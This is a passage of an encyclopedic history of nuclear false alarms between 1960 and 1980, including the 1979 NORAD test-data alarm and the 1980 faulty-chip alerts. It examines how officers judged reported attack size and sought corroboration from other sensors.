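# Nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1995 and the judgement of attack size

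## How a missile warning is assessed

A nuclear false alarm is a warning of nuclear attack when none has occurred. Causes have included test data in the wrong computer, a failed chip, reflected sunlight and a scientific rocket. Between 1979 and 1995, four such alarms (two in the United States, one in the Soviet Union and one in Russia) reached officers who had minutes to judge them and whose governments might have fired nuclear weapons in reply. An officer can judge an alarm by asking whether a real attacker would launch the reported attack. This plausibility check considers the attack size, meaning the number of missiles or warheads reported, and the attack pattern, meaning the missiles' launch points, timing, tracks and targets. An officer can also seek corroboration by comparing the report with other sensors or with the raw sensor data.

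### From sensor to command post

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) divides the American system into three parts: sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication lines that process and distribute the data, and command posts where officers assess it. Senators Hart and Goldwater had investigated the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee after the alarms of June 1980.

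Satellites with infrared sensors detect the first sign of a launch, the heat of the missile's motor, shortly after the missile leaves the ground. Computers compare its heat signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then track the missile or its warhead by bouncing radio pulses off it. In 1980 the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with stations in Greenland, Alaska and England, covered the northern routes that intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) would take from the Soviet Union. Newer Pave Paws radars scanned the Atlantic and Pacific for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and two older radars in Florida scanned the Gulf of Mexico.

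Under the American practice of dual phenomenology, officers treated an attack as confirmed only after two sensors that use different physical effects, such as infrared and radar, had both detected it. The reasoning is that an event that causes a false detection by one kind of sensor will seldom cause one by the other. For example, various things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a missile motor's, but a radar will not find a warhead flying away from them.

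The data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, assessed missile warnings for the continent. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon and its alternate (ANMCC) at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars fed all four posts directly. Every other radar fed only NORAD, which analysed the data and sent the results to the other three. NORAD also sent them its analysis of the data on submarine-launched missiles, so an officer at SAC or the Pentagon had two displays of the same supposed submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers.

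That duplication mattered because dual phenomenology guards only against sensor errors, not against a computer or communications device further down the line that generates false missile data. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year. An officer could catch such a fault by checking the direct feed.

### The minutes available

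A Soviet ICBM would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and an SLBM fired from near the coast far less. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the NMCC telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that a radar had detected an SLBM launch off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

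The sensor determined how much of a missile's flight time an officer could use. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once secret study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the figures. BMEWS provided a minimum of close to 15 minutes' warning before impact, with a rough count of the warheads and an approximate time and area of impact. An interim network of coastal radars provided three to seven minutes' warning of SLBMs. Infrared satellites, the first of which became operational in 1971, were expected to extend the warning of an ICBM attack to perhaps 27 minutes.

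Dual phenomenology also delays confirmation. If a satellite reports ICBMs 27 minutes before impact and the radars cannot confirm them until 15 minutes before, an officer who insists on both sensors may wait 12 minutes. During that time the officer has no radar evidence for or against an attack, but can re-examine the satellite data and consider whether the reported attack makes sense. This plausibility check therefore has the most influence early in an alarm, before the other evidence arrives.

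The wait would be harmless if a country could absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards. In the early 1960s American planners expected to do roughly that, Wainstein and colleagues recount, because they thought the new Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles in submarines could survive a first strike. Warning mattered mainly for the bombers, which could escape only by taking off. Unlike missiles, bombers could also turn back if the alarm proved false.

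Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the attacking warheads land, so that the enemy's warheads hit empty silos. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports the view of Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, that safeguards weakened once an option of this kind, "launch under attack", entered American war plans in the late 1970s. Commanders had previously needed confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred, but the new option required the president to decide within the missiles' half-hour flight time. Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff, later wrote that Brzezinski expected the president to have three to seven minutes to decide. The rest of the half hour had to cover detection, assessment, telephone calls and the transmission of orders.

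An attack could also destroy the means of assessing it. Hart and Goldwater warned that SLBMs could knock out a large part of the ground sensors and command posts, leaving the country to depend mainly on aircraft that had taken off in time. Officers therefore had reason to take precautions early but wait before doing anything irrevocable. The American procedure of raising the alarm in steps was meant to allow both.

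### The three levels of conference

When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four command posts joined a conference call. The lowest level of call was the missile display conference, in which duty officers evaluated what the sensors had detected. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 (about four a day) and 2,159 in the first half of 1980 (about twelve a day). Each resulted from a physical event that a sensor had detected or from a change in the sensors' positioning or set-up. A further 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with detected events that might have threatened North America.

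There were so many of these calls because engineers had to make the sensors sensitive enough to miss no launch, which meant they also regularly detected things that were not launches. The officers on duty had dealt with 147 possible threats in eighteen months, none of which was real. This experience steadies people, but it could also teach them to expect a false alarm.

If the commander of NORAD saw a possible threat, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to determine the nature of the threat and order first steps to protect the forces. Four were held in 1979 and 1980, prompted by a decaying rocket body (October 1979), simulated attack data (November 1979), a Soviet training launch from the Kuril Islands (March 1980) and a faulty chip (June 1980). Odom (1980) explained to Brzezinski in *Threat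 Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that, in the March case, the projected fan of one missile's track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second alarm from the chip fault, on 6 June, did not lead to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Only the November and June conferences belong to the four alarms of 1979 to 1995. The October conference still shows that an alarm could go beyond the lowest level when the apparent attack was small, because a single supposed missile was enough to convene it. The November conference followed indications of a mass raid.

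The highest level was the missile attack conference, which brought in all senior officials, including the president. A medium or high assessment from NORAD would have raised a threat assessment conference directly to this level. When the senators wrote in October 1980, nobody had convened a missile attack conference.

### The Soviet system

The Soviet Union built its warning system from the same kinds of parts. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the physicist Geoffrey Forden described satellites named Oko ("Eye") that followed elongated orbits and spent much of their time high above northern Europe. While American satellites looked down on the whole face of the Earth, the Oko satellites looked across its edge towards US missile fields, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space. Soviet designers chose this angle to reduce the chance that light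 from clouds or snow would resemble a launch.

The satellite data went to a secret bunker, Serpukhov-15, where a duty officer judged it. Radars around the Soviet border supplied the second kind of evidence. Like the American radars, they could detect an ICBM only after it had risen above the horizon, well into its flight. The General Staff, the central command of the Soviet armed forces, was above the bunker in the chain of command and would have taken a confirmed warning to the political leadership. No Soviet counterpart to the Senate report has been published, so it is not known how many false detections these officers handled in an ordinary year.

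Soviet leaders particularly feared a decapitation strike, a small, fast attack meant to destroy leaders or command links before they could order retaliation. In response, the Soviet Union developed a system named Perimeter in the 1980s. According to the National Security Archive, if contact with the leadership had ceased and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could send up rockets that would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders some reason not to hurry, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

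### Why both sides expected a massive first strike

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at Serpukhov-15 during the 1983 alarm, had heard repeatedly that the United States would start a war with one massive strike. According to Forden, Petrov understood that the purpose would be to overwhelm the Soviet forces. American planners expected much the same of the Soviet Union because of the number of targets.

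A first strike succeeds only if it destroys most of the weapons that could strike back. The United States had 2,650 major strategic delivery systems (missiles and bombers) in 1968, according to Wainstein and colleagues. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II arms treaty in June 1979, they declared 1,054 American and 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers, nearly all in hardened underground silos. Planners commonly assumed two warheads for each silo because one might fail or miss. At that rate, a Soviet attack on the American silos alone would have needed 2,108 warheads, and an American attack on the Soviet silos 2,796. Attacking bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts would have required more. Submarines at sea would survive regardless, so an attacker had even less reason to leave hundreds of silos untouched.

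An attack could involve far fewer missiles than warheads. The largest Soviet ICBM carried up to ten warheads, so 211 of them could in principle have delivered the 2,108 warheads. An officer who reads "200" on a display needs to know whether that means missiles or warheads.

The arithmetic also does not show how an attack would look in its opening minutes. In the sequence that Hart and Goldwater thought most likely, the satellites would report launches first, Pave Paws would detect the SLBMs within minutes, and BMEWS would detect the ICBMs several minutes later. The first few missiles on a display might be the start of a very large attack, or they might be the whole of a decapitation strike or of one of the limited nuclear attacks for which American planners had prepared options.

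Exercises had shown that even with two warning systems working, leaders would have to decide whether to retaliate knowing little more than that a large number of warheads was on its way. Supporters of infrared satellites in the 1960s wanted to reduce this uncertainty, and they did not assume that a small attack was a false alarm. Wainstein and colleagues report that these supporters hoped to learn whether one or a few impacts were accidental or the start of a salvo, and whether the attacker was aiming at forces, cities or both.

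The Oregon alarm of October 1979 illustrates the difference between the two checks. An officer who doubts the alarm because no government would start a nuclear war with one missile is checking plausibility. An officer who asks whether a satellite detected a motor burning off the Oregon coast is seeking corroboration. The two checks can give different results. A lone missile might make sense as an attempt to kill the president, but the absence of any infrared detection would still be strong evidence that the alarm was false. A warning of two thousand missiles would easily pass the plausibility check but would still need confirmation from a second sensor.

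### The moon echo of October 1960

American officers faced a well-known false alarm before they had satellites to consult. In October 1960 BMEWS consisted of one station, at Thule in Greenland, which had reached initial operating status on the first of the month. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an internal Air Force history by Ray, explains how the station worked. Four fixed radars, each with a reflector 400 feet wide, swept two fans of radio energy across the Arctic sky at elevations of 3.5 and 7 degrees. A computer used the position, course and speed of an object in the fans to estimate its trajectory and forecast where it would land, to within a radius of 300 miles. Thule did not have the separate tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms until July 1961, when builders completed it.

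On 5 October the moon rose into the fans and set off an alarm at level five, then the highest, at NORAD's operations centre. Echoes appeared first in the lower fan and, after about twenty minutes, in the upper one. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had led the building of BMEWS, explains that radar pulses had travelled 240,000 miles to the moon and returned after 2.6 seconds, and that on the screens they looked just like reflections from much nearer missiles. A radar measures distance by the delay between pulse and echo. An echo from 3,000 miles, about the limit of the radar's intended range, returns in roughly a thirtieth of a second. Since Thule sent out many pulses in 2.6 seconds, its equipment could match an echo from the moon to a recent pulse and place the object only thousands of miles away.

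The two official histories agree that officers rejected the report because the system predicted no impact points. Ray writes that NORAD staff treated it as false, and Wainstein and colleagues add that SAC did too. Engineers then changed the equipment so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer.

The attack size is much less certain, as neither history gives a number of missiles. The closest to a contemporary figure is in Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a television re-creation broadcast while John F. Kennedy was president. The review mentions more than a hundred unknown objects, with no point of origin and no predicted impacts. The programme mixed documentary with drama, so its figure is weak evidence. Later accounts differ. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* refers to dozens of missiles, while Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes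 a massive attack reported with 99.9 percent certainty. The alarm level shows that the computer rated the threat as grave, but it does not give the number of missiles.

If the figure of more than a hundred is right, the size of the reported attack gave the officers little reason to doubt it. When the Air Force planned BMEWS in 1957, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 ICBMs by 1960. A report of that many would have looked like the entire force arriving at once, as expected in a first strike. The missing impact points were a gap in the radar's own results, which an officer could notice without any theory of what Soviet leaders wanted. Rejecting the warning on that basis was therefore closer to corroboration than to a plausibility check.

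One popular account, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, includes a plausibility check. A NORAD commander named Slemon asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is, learns that he is at the United Nations in New York, and calls off the alert because the Soviets were unlikely to bomb their own leader. Khrushchev was in New York that week, but neither official history mentions the question. Even in this account, the commander doubts the warning because of Khrushchev's location, not the number of missiles.

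## November 1979: a simulated attack of realistic size

On 9 November 1979 the displays at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack on North America. The displayed missiles came from a test scenario that had got into the live system. The scenario imitated a full-scale attack, so the officers on duty had no reason to doubt the warning based on the number of missiles. They rejected it within minutes because the satellites and radars were working and had detected nothing.

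The best source for those minutes is a top-secret memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Odom (1979) forwarded it to Brzezinski on 21 November under the title *NORAD False Alarm*, commenting that Brown added very little to what Brzezinski had already told Carter. Brown defended the warning system as well as describing it, and he ended with a list of points to stress if Congress, the press or allies asked questions.

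### How the test data reached the displays

In 1979 NORAD was bringing a new computer system, 427M, into service and had to test its software against simulated attacks. By 1981 the system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The simulated attack entered a segment called the NORAD Computer System, which processed missile data, displayed it and sent out warnings.

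NORAD officials had seen that testing on these computers was a problem and had asked for an isolated system for tests. After the alarm, NORAD briefers told Senator Hart that the request had failed for "lack of funds". The National Security Archive published their account of the briefing.

Accounts of the error differ. Newspapers, citing Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) also blames a technician and a training tape, while *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a test disk instead of a tape. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* (on a US Space Force website) says that testers ran a simulation on the operational system when they should have used an off-line backup. The National Security Archive rejects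 the story of the wrong tape. It says software was simulating an attack to test the 427M computers, and the simulation "inexplicably" transferred to the regular warning display.

NORAD's investigators were less definite about the cause than most of these writers. Their commander, General James Hartinger, summarised four months of their work in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff in March 1980. Hartinger (1980) wrote that the failure had occurred in a machine called the Message Generator Recorder, but that the investigators could not reproduce it. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. The machine's name suggests that it played back recorded messages, so a tape may well have had some part in the alarm. The investigation does not support the more specific claim that someone picked up the wrong tape.

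The remedy depended on the cause. More careful operators could prevent a mix-up of tapes, but if test data could reach the live displays by a route nobody could find, it was safer to move testing to separate computers.

### The first eight minutes

NORAD's system forwarded warnings automatically, so the attack also appeared at command centres elsewhere in the United States, in Canada and in Britain. All these displays repeated the output of one computer system, so their agreement was no evidence of a real attack. But a local glitch seemed unlikely to Wright because the attack appeared at SAC, the NMCC and the ANMCC as well as NORAD.

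NORAD's staff began the procedures for a mass missile raid while the deputy director for operations at the NMCC called a threat assessment conference. According to Brown's memorandum, officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed within sixty seconds that the warning did not match the data they were receiving directly from the sensors. Inconsistencies began to appear at NORAD after about a minute. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference concluded that the threat was false.

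The National Security Archive reports that NORAD launched ten fighters during the alarm. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary. Brown told Carter that officials were revising the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's short note *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times. In its account, the test data ran on the live system for three minutes, and eight minutes after the data appeared, NORAD assessed that no strategic attack was under way. The eight-minute figure and Brown's could both be right if Brown timed the conference's conclusion and the Foundation timed NORAD's formal assessment.

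In 2020, the National Security Archive contradicted both by writing, in the heading of a document collection, that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This is probably a mistake. NORAD reported its verdict as a level of "assessed confidence", and Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that the level had been "no" in all seven false alarms since 1960. Someone summarising a document with this wording could easily miss the "no".

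The conference procedure is also evidence against the heading, because a medium or high assessment from NORAD would have led directly to a missile attack conference, and nobody convened one. This argument assumes that officers followed the rules, which they did not always do. During the Oregon alarm a month earlier, the duty officer should technically have started a NUCFLASH call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones. He kept to a threat assessment conference, as Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. But even if officers also broke the rules in November, it would be hard to explain why NORAD would have declared an attack two minutes after the conference had dismissed it.

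### An attack of the expected size

Brown wrote that the staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the display was false, and he thought they had been right to begin the mass-raid procedures. The display showed more than 200 SLBMs in flight. Wright adds that the attack appeared to be aimed at nuclear command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, so its targets as well as its size matched the first strike that American planners expected.

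The total number of missiles is uncertain. UPI (2019) refers to hundreds, while the Archive's 2020 heading gives 1,400. Brown's figure covers only SLBMs, so it is compatible with a total of 1,400. The other 1,200 or so would then have been ICBMs, equal to about six in seven of the launchers the Soviet Union had declared that June. Two more figures, 250 and 2,200, come from Brzezinski's recollection of a telephone call that may have been about a different alarm.

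All these totals could pass the plausibility check, even 250 if the missiles were the largest Soviet ICBMs.

The check was weak here because the test scenario and the officers' idea of a plausible attack had much the same origin. Planners estimated how the Soviet Union would probably strike, the military simulated such strikes, and officers practised responding to them. The more closely a simulation followed the planners' expectations, the less an officer could learn by comparing it with those expectations. Software trained on simulated attacks would have the same weakness.

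Officers could still have found an attack implausible for political reasons. Wright thinks that low tension between the two countries made people somewhat sceptical from the start, although the National Security Archive says relations had worsened over the previous year. Defense Department officials told reporters that the alert had met with scepticism, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report. NORAD's briefers told Hart that almost from the start their officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning.

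None of these accounts mentions an officer who found the number of missiles odd. Brown dated the early doubts at NORAD to about a minute after the alarm, when the inconsistencies began to emerge. This timing suggests that the doubts came mainly from the sensors.

### What the sensors had not detected

Brown told Carter that the infrared satellites and their communications links were operating normally but showed nothing that corroborated the launches on NORAD's display. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

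A sensor's failure to detect an attack is evidence against the attack only if the sensor should have detected it by then. In a real attack, the satellites should have detected the launches almost at once, and the coastal radars should have detected the SLBMs within minutes. A lack of echoes at the BMEWS stations would have meant little so early, because the ICBMs would not yet have been in view of the radars there.

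The direct lines from the sensors to the command posts were essential. Smith writes that the simulation included launch messages from both radars and satellites. If so, an officer who relied only on NORAD's processed data could have believed that two kinds of sensor agreed, as dual phenomenology requires. Officers at SAC and the NMCC could check that data against their direct feeds. According to Wright, NORAD was also in contact with the radar sites and learned that the radars were not detecting an attack.

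Brown concluded that the system had worked as designed, because redundant sources of information had allowed people to overrule a computer's mistake. The events of 9 November support him, but the conditions that day were favourable. Wright argues that the false alarm would have been much more serious if communications had failed or the radars had detected unrelated missiles. The Stanford scholar Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, makes a similar point about what could have happened if a Soviet missile test had taken place at the same time.

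Such a coincidence was quite possible. The Oregon alarm had occurred only five weeks earlier, and the Soviet Union launched four SLBMs for training four months later, in March 1980. One real detection would not have matched a display of more than 200 SLBMs, but officers could no longer have relied on there being no detections at all.

### Whether nuclear forces went on alert

Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear forces. Several later writers disagree. Wright states that missile crews went on heightened alert and that bomber crews went to their aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar account but says the missile crews went on the highest alert. Kimball (2019) states that both the bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

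The three accounts are not fully independent, since Wright was writing on the Union of Concerned Scientists' own blog. The writers may also have confused November 1979 with June 1980, when SAC crews did start their engines. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret, soon after the event, about something that SAC's records could easily disprove.

One piece of evidence favours the later writers. Hart and Goldwater found that until June 1980 SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. If that rule already applied in November, an officer who followed it would have sent crews to their aircraft. Brown's statement is still the better evidence, but it does not explain why SAC did not react as it did the following June.

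Unlike the other writers, Smith claims that the military notified the president and that the Soviet Union detected the American alert and raised its own. The first claim conflicts with Hart, who asked NORAD why nobody had informed the president or the defense secretary. The National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the alarm before the press reported it.

### Brzezinski's telephone call

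The best-known story about the alarm comes from Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski and published it in 1996 in an account that the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski said he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets before he called Carter. He was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and he told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. In the second call, Odom reported 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had shown no launches.

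Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes in the computer system, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012. Others have since dated the call to 3 June 1980. Two versions of one article, published within weeks of each other, give different dates. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) links the call to the November alarm, while Kimball's version dates it to June.

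The hour fits the June alarm well, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, according to Hart and Goldwater. A White House memorandum written three days later referred to a conference call "in the early morning". Odom had listened to that call and described it as "eerie", a word quoted in the National Security Archive's 2020 heading. The rising count also resembles the June alarm, when SAC's display showed two SLBMs and then more. The figure of 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, the digits that the June fault produced, although 250 also contains a five.

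If Odom's calls came in November, he would have had to make all three, with pauses between them, during an alarm that the conference dismissed in under six minutes. UPI does place the November alarm at 3 a.m., but its writer may have taken that time from the story of the calls.

The June date has weaknesses too. Gates's account mentions exercise tapes, and Odom remarked that he had monitored the call. If he addressed that remark to Brzezinski, as he did his other memoranda on false alarms, he seems to have been informing someone who had slept through the night. Brzezinski or Gates may also have combined memories of several alarms, including the Oregon alarm, which had reached Odom at night. June 1980 is the more likely date, but the surviving evidence does not settle it.

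Pentagon officials told reporters in November that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders. The National Security Archive treats this statement as misleading because of Odom's call to Brzezinski. If Odom made that call in June, it is not a reason to doubt the officials.

Whichever date is correct, the number of missiles did not make Brzezinski suspicious. He took the larger figure to mean that the attack was all-out, and he prepared to call the president. He stopped when he learned that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

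### Brezhnev's protest

American newspapers reported the false alert on 11 November, and three days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret message. The National Security Archive has published the exchange that followed. Brezhnev called the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was especially troubled by reports that top American leaders had not known about it at the time. The Pentagon's public reassurance that the alert had not been serious enough to reach the top therefore alarmed the Soviet leadership.

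Pentagon officials drafted a stiff reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the draft was gratuitously insulting. He thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviet Union for worrying, since such alerts were not rare and he had noticed "complacency" about them among American officials. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance approved the harsher version by accident, and a State Department official delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. The Soviets replied later that month that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

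Meanwhile, American diplomats had briefed the NATO allies, who were debating whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. The diplomats correctly blamed the false alarm on the transmission of part of a test tape. They also said that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, which Sagan later showed to be untrue.

### Test data again in March 1980

Brown had told Carter that this kind of incident could not recur, because NORAD would no longer connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. Four months later, test data passed as real on two successive days. Two Pentagon memoranda of 7 March, filed together as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), describe these events.

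On 5 March engineers were testing a West Coast Pave Paws radar that was not yet in service. Two simulations had run successfully, but during the next, the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference a minute later. Staff recognised the error immediately.

The test on 6 March involved a warning satellite and the command posts at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. All participants had received 72 hours' notice, warning lights at NORAD indicated that a test was in progress, and a telephone line connected everyone. But a switch at the satellite's ground station in Australia was set wrongly, and test data went out as real. NORAD held a missile display conference four minutes after the order to move the switch. In the two memoranda, the Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator in Australia, while William Perry, the under secretary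 for research and engineering, blamed someone at Buckley, in the United States, for giving the wrong order.

No forces reacted on either day. Brown's rule had failed to keep test data out of the live system, but the advance notice made the error of 6 March easy to recognise. Officers had no such notice the previous November. The notice also carried a risk, because officers who expect simulated missiles might mistake real ones for part of the test. On 14 March, a week after the two memoranda, Hartinger assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. He added that NORAD still needed a test facility separate from Cheyenne Mountain.

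The Air Force built the facility in Colorado Springs for $16 million, according to GAO. It duplicated the functions of the 427M system so that engineers could test new software, including under heavy loads, without using the live computers. Hart and Goldwater report that it had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. Officials approved the need and the purchase in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. NORAD also set up a unit to keep test data separate from real data during exercises that had to use operational radars and command posts. Smith, whose article is largely a profile of the unit, writes that it supervises about 150 test and exercise set-ups a year and has had no such incident since 1980.

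The test facility began operating on 29 September 1980. In June of that year, NORAD had sent out further false warnings because a chip failed in the live system's communications equipment. Separate computers for testing would not have prevented that fault.

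## Spring 1980: missile counts that contradicted one another

The American warning system raised two kinds of alarm in the spring of 1980. In March the sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles, and at first it seemed that one might be heading for North America. In May and June a faulty chip sent the command posts missile counts that no sensor had produced, and the counts differed from post to post.

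### Real missiles in March

On 15 March the Soviet Union launched SLBMs from the Kuril Islands, north-east of Japan, to train its troops. Launches from there were not unusual, but one missile had an unusual "threat fan", GAO's term for the range of points where a missile could land given its direction and trajectory. This missile's fan reached the United States. A threat fan is widest early in the flight, when sensors have tracked the missile for only a short distance.

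NORAD and the NMCC called a threat assessment conference. Odom told Brzezinski that it ended five minutes later, when officers had determined that the impact points of both missiles were in Kamchatka, the Soviet peninsula just north of the islands. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post started to roll as the conference began. Odom thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference, but he had heard enough on the line to consider it prudent.

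Odom mentioned two missile tracks, whereas Hart and Goldwater counted four missiles. Odom was writing within a day of the call and may have included only the tracks that the officers discussed, but nobody has reconciled the two figures. The dates also differ, but only because Odom gave the time of the conference in Washington, 9:32 p.m. on 14 March, which was 15 March in Greenwich Mean Time.

As in the Oregon alarm of the previous October, the officers convened the conference even though there were very few missiles, this time because of where one of them might land. They ended the alarm by working out where the missiles would come down, which is part of the attack pattern. Corroboration could not have ended it, since the missiles were real and a second sensor might well have detected them too.

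Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the Soviet Union conducted about 50 to 60 test launches a year. Duty officers dismissed most of them quickly because the tracks pointed in harmless directions, but a few remained in question long enough for SAC to take precautions.

### How a line check became an attack warning

The alarms of May and June began in a routine test of the telephone lines. NORAD constantly sent messages to SAC, the NMCC, the ANMCC and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa so that each could check its line was working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of ICBMs and SLBMs.

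A minicomputer called a communications multiplexer put these messages together. When one of its chips failed, it began replacing some zeros with 2s. Hart and Goldwater found that both the command posts that received the 2s and the positions of the 2s in the message were random. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, producing a warning of two missiles or of 200.

Two features of the design let the error through. The messages carried none of the standard codes for detecting errors, as Borning pointed out in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). NORAD also could not see the false counts it was sending, because the data reached its own screen by another route, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum that Brown sent to Carter on 7 June.

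Random 2s can explain 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020, but not the 6 or 9,000 that a display showed on two occasions. If the equipment stored each decimal digit as four binary digits, as was common, a single wrong binary digit would turn 0 (0000) into 2 (0010). A 6 (0110) would require a second error, and a 9 (1001) would require errors in two other binary digits. The chip may have failed in more than one way, or something else may have contributed.

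After the first June alarm, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the cause was still unknown and that "the mysteries in this incident" had disturbed the Defense Department. By the middle of the month, a task force had identified the 46-cent chip as the most likely cause. Four laboratories and companies then examined the tarnish on its pins, and all concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure. In July, Brown reported that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again under test, and the National Security Archive notes that Carter put an exclamation mark beside this sentence. The chip remains the best explanation because the false counts came from the machine that contained it and the engineers who analysed the failures blamed it, but nobody showed exactly how it had failed.

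### The counts at each command post

Brown's memorandum of 7 June gives the numbers on the displays. Hart and Goldwater give the 18-second interval and identify the first missiles shown on 3 June as submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

| Date | Time after the day's first false display | Command post | Missiles displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 0 | SAC | 2,020, for six seconds |
| 28 May | Almost the same time | ANMCC | 9,000, about as briefly |
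| 3 June | 0 | SAC | 2 SLBMs |
| 3 June | 18 seconds | SAC | 200 SLBMs |
| 3 June | 6 minutes | SAC | 2,020 ICBMs |
| 3 June | 12 minutes | NMCC | 200 SLBMs |
| 3 June | Soon after the NMCC called a conference | Probably the NMCC | 220 ICBMs, all supposedly landed already |
| 6 June | 0 | SAC | 2,000 ICBMs |
| 6 June | A few seconds | NMCC | 6 |
| 6 June | A few seconds | ANMCC | 2,020 |

A plausibility check would have caught some of these numbers but not others. Two or six missiles were far too few for a first strike against American forces. Two hundred SLBMs was close to the figure on the realistic display of November 1979. If 2,020 meant missiles, it exceeded the 1,398 ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had declared a year earlier, but if it meant warheads, it was about the number needed to attack the American silos. The figure of 9,000 was more than six times the number of declared launchers.

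During the first minutes of 3 June, SAC's display showed 200 SLBMs while the other posts had no warning. The officers could discover this contradiction only by talking to one another, so an officer who saw only one screen might have had no reason to question the number on it.

### Why the officers rejected the counts

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that on 3 June all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the displays did not follow the logical sequence of a missile attack, and the posts were receiving very different numbers.

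Officers at SAC and the NMCC could check the missile counts against sensor data. Their direct feeds showed that neither the satellites nor the Pave Paws radars had detected 200 SLBMs. To check SAC's count of 2,020 ICBMs, they could view the satellite data themselves but had to ask NORAD about the BMEWS radars.

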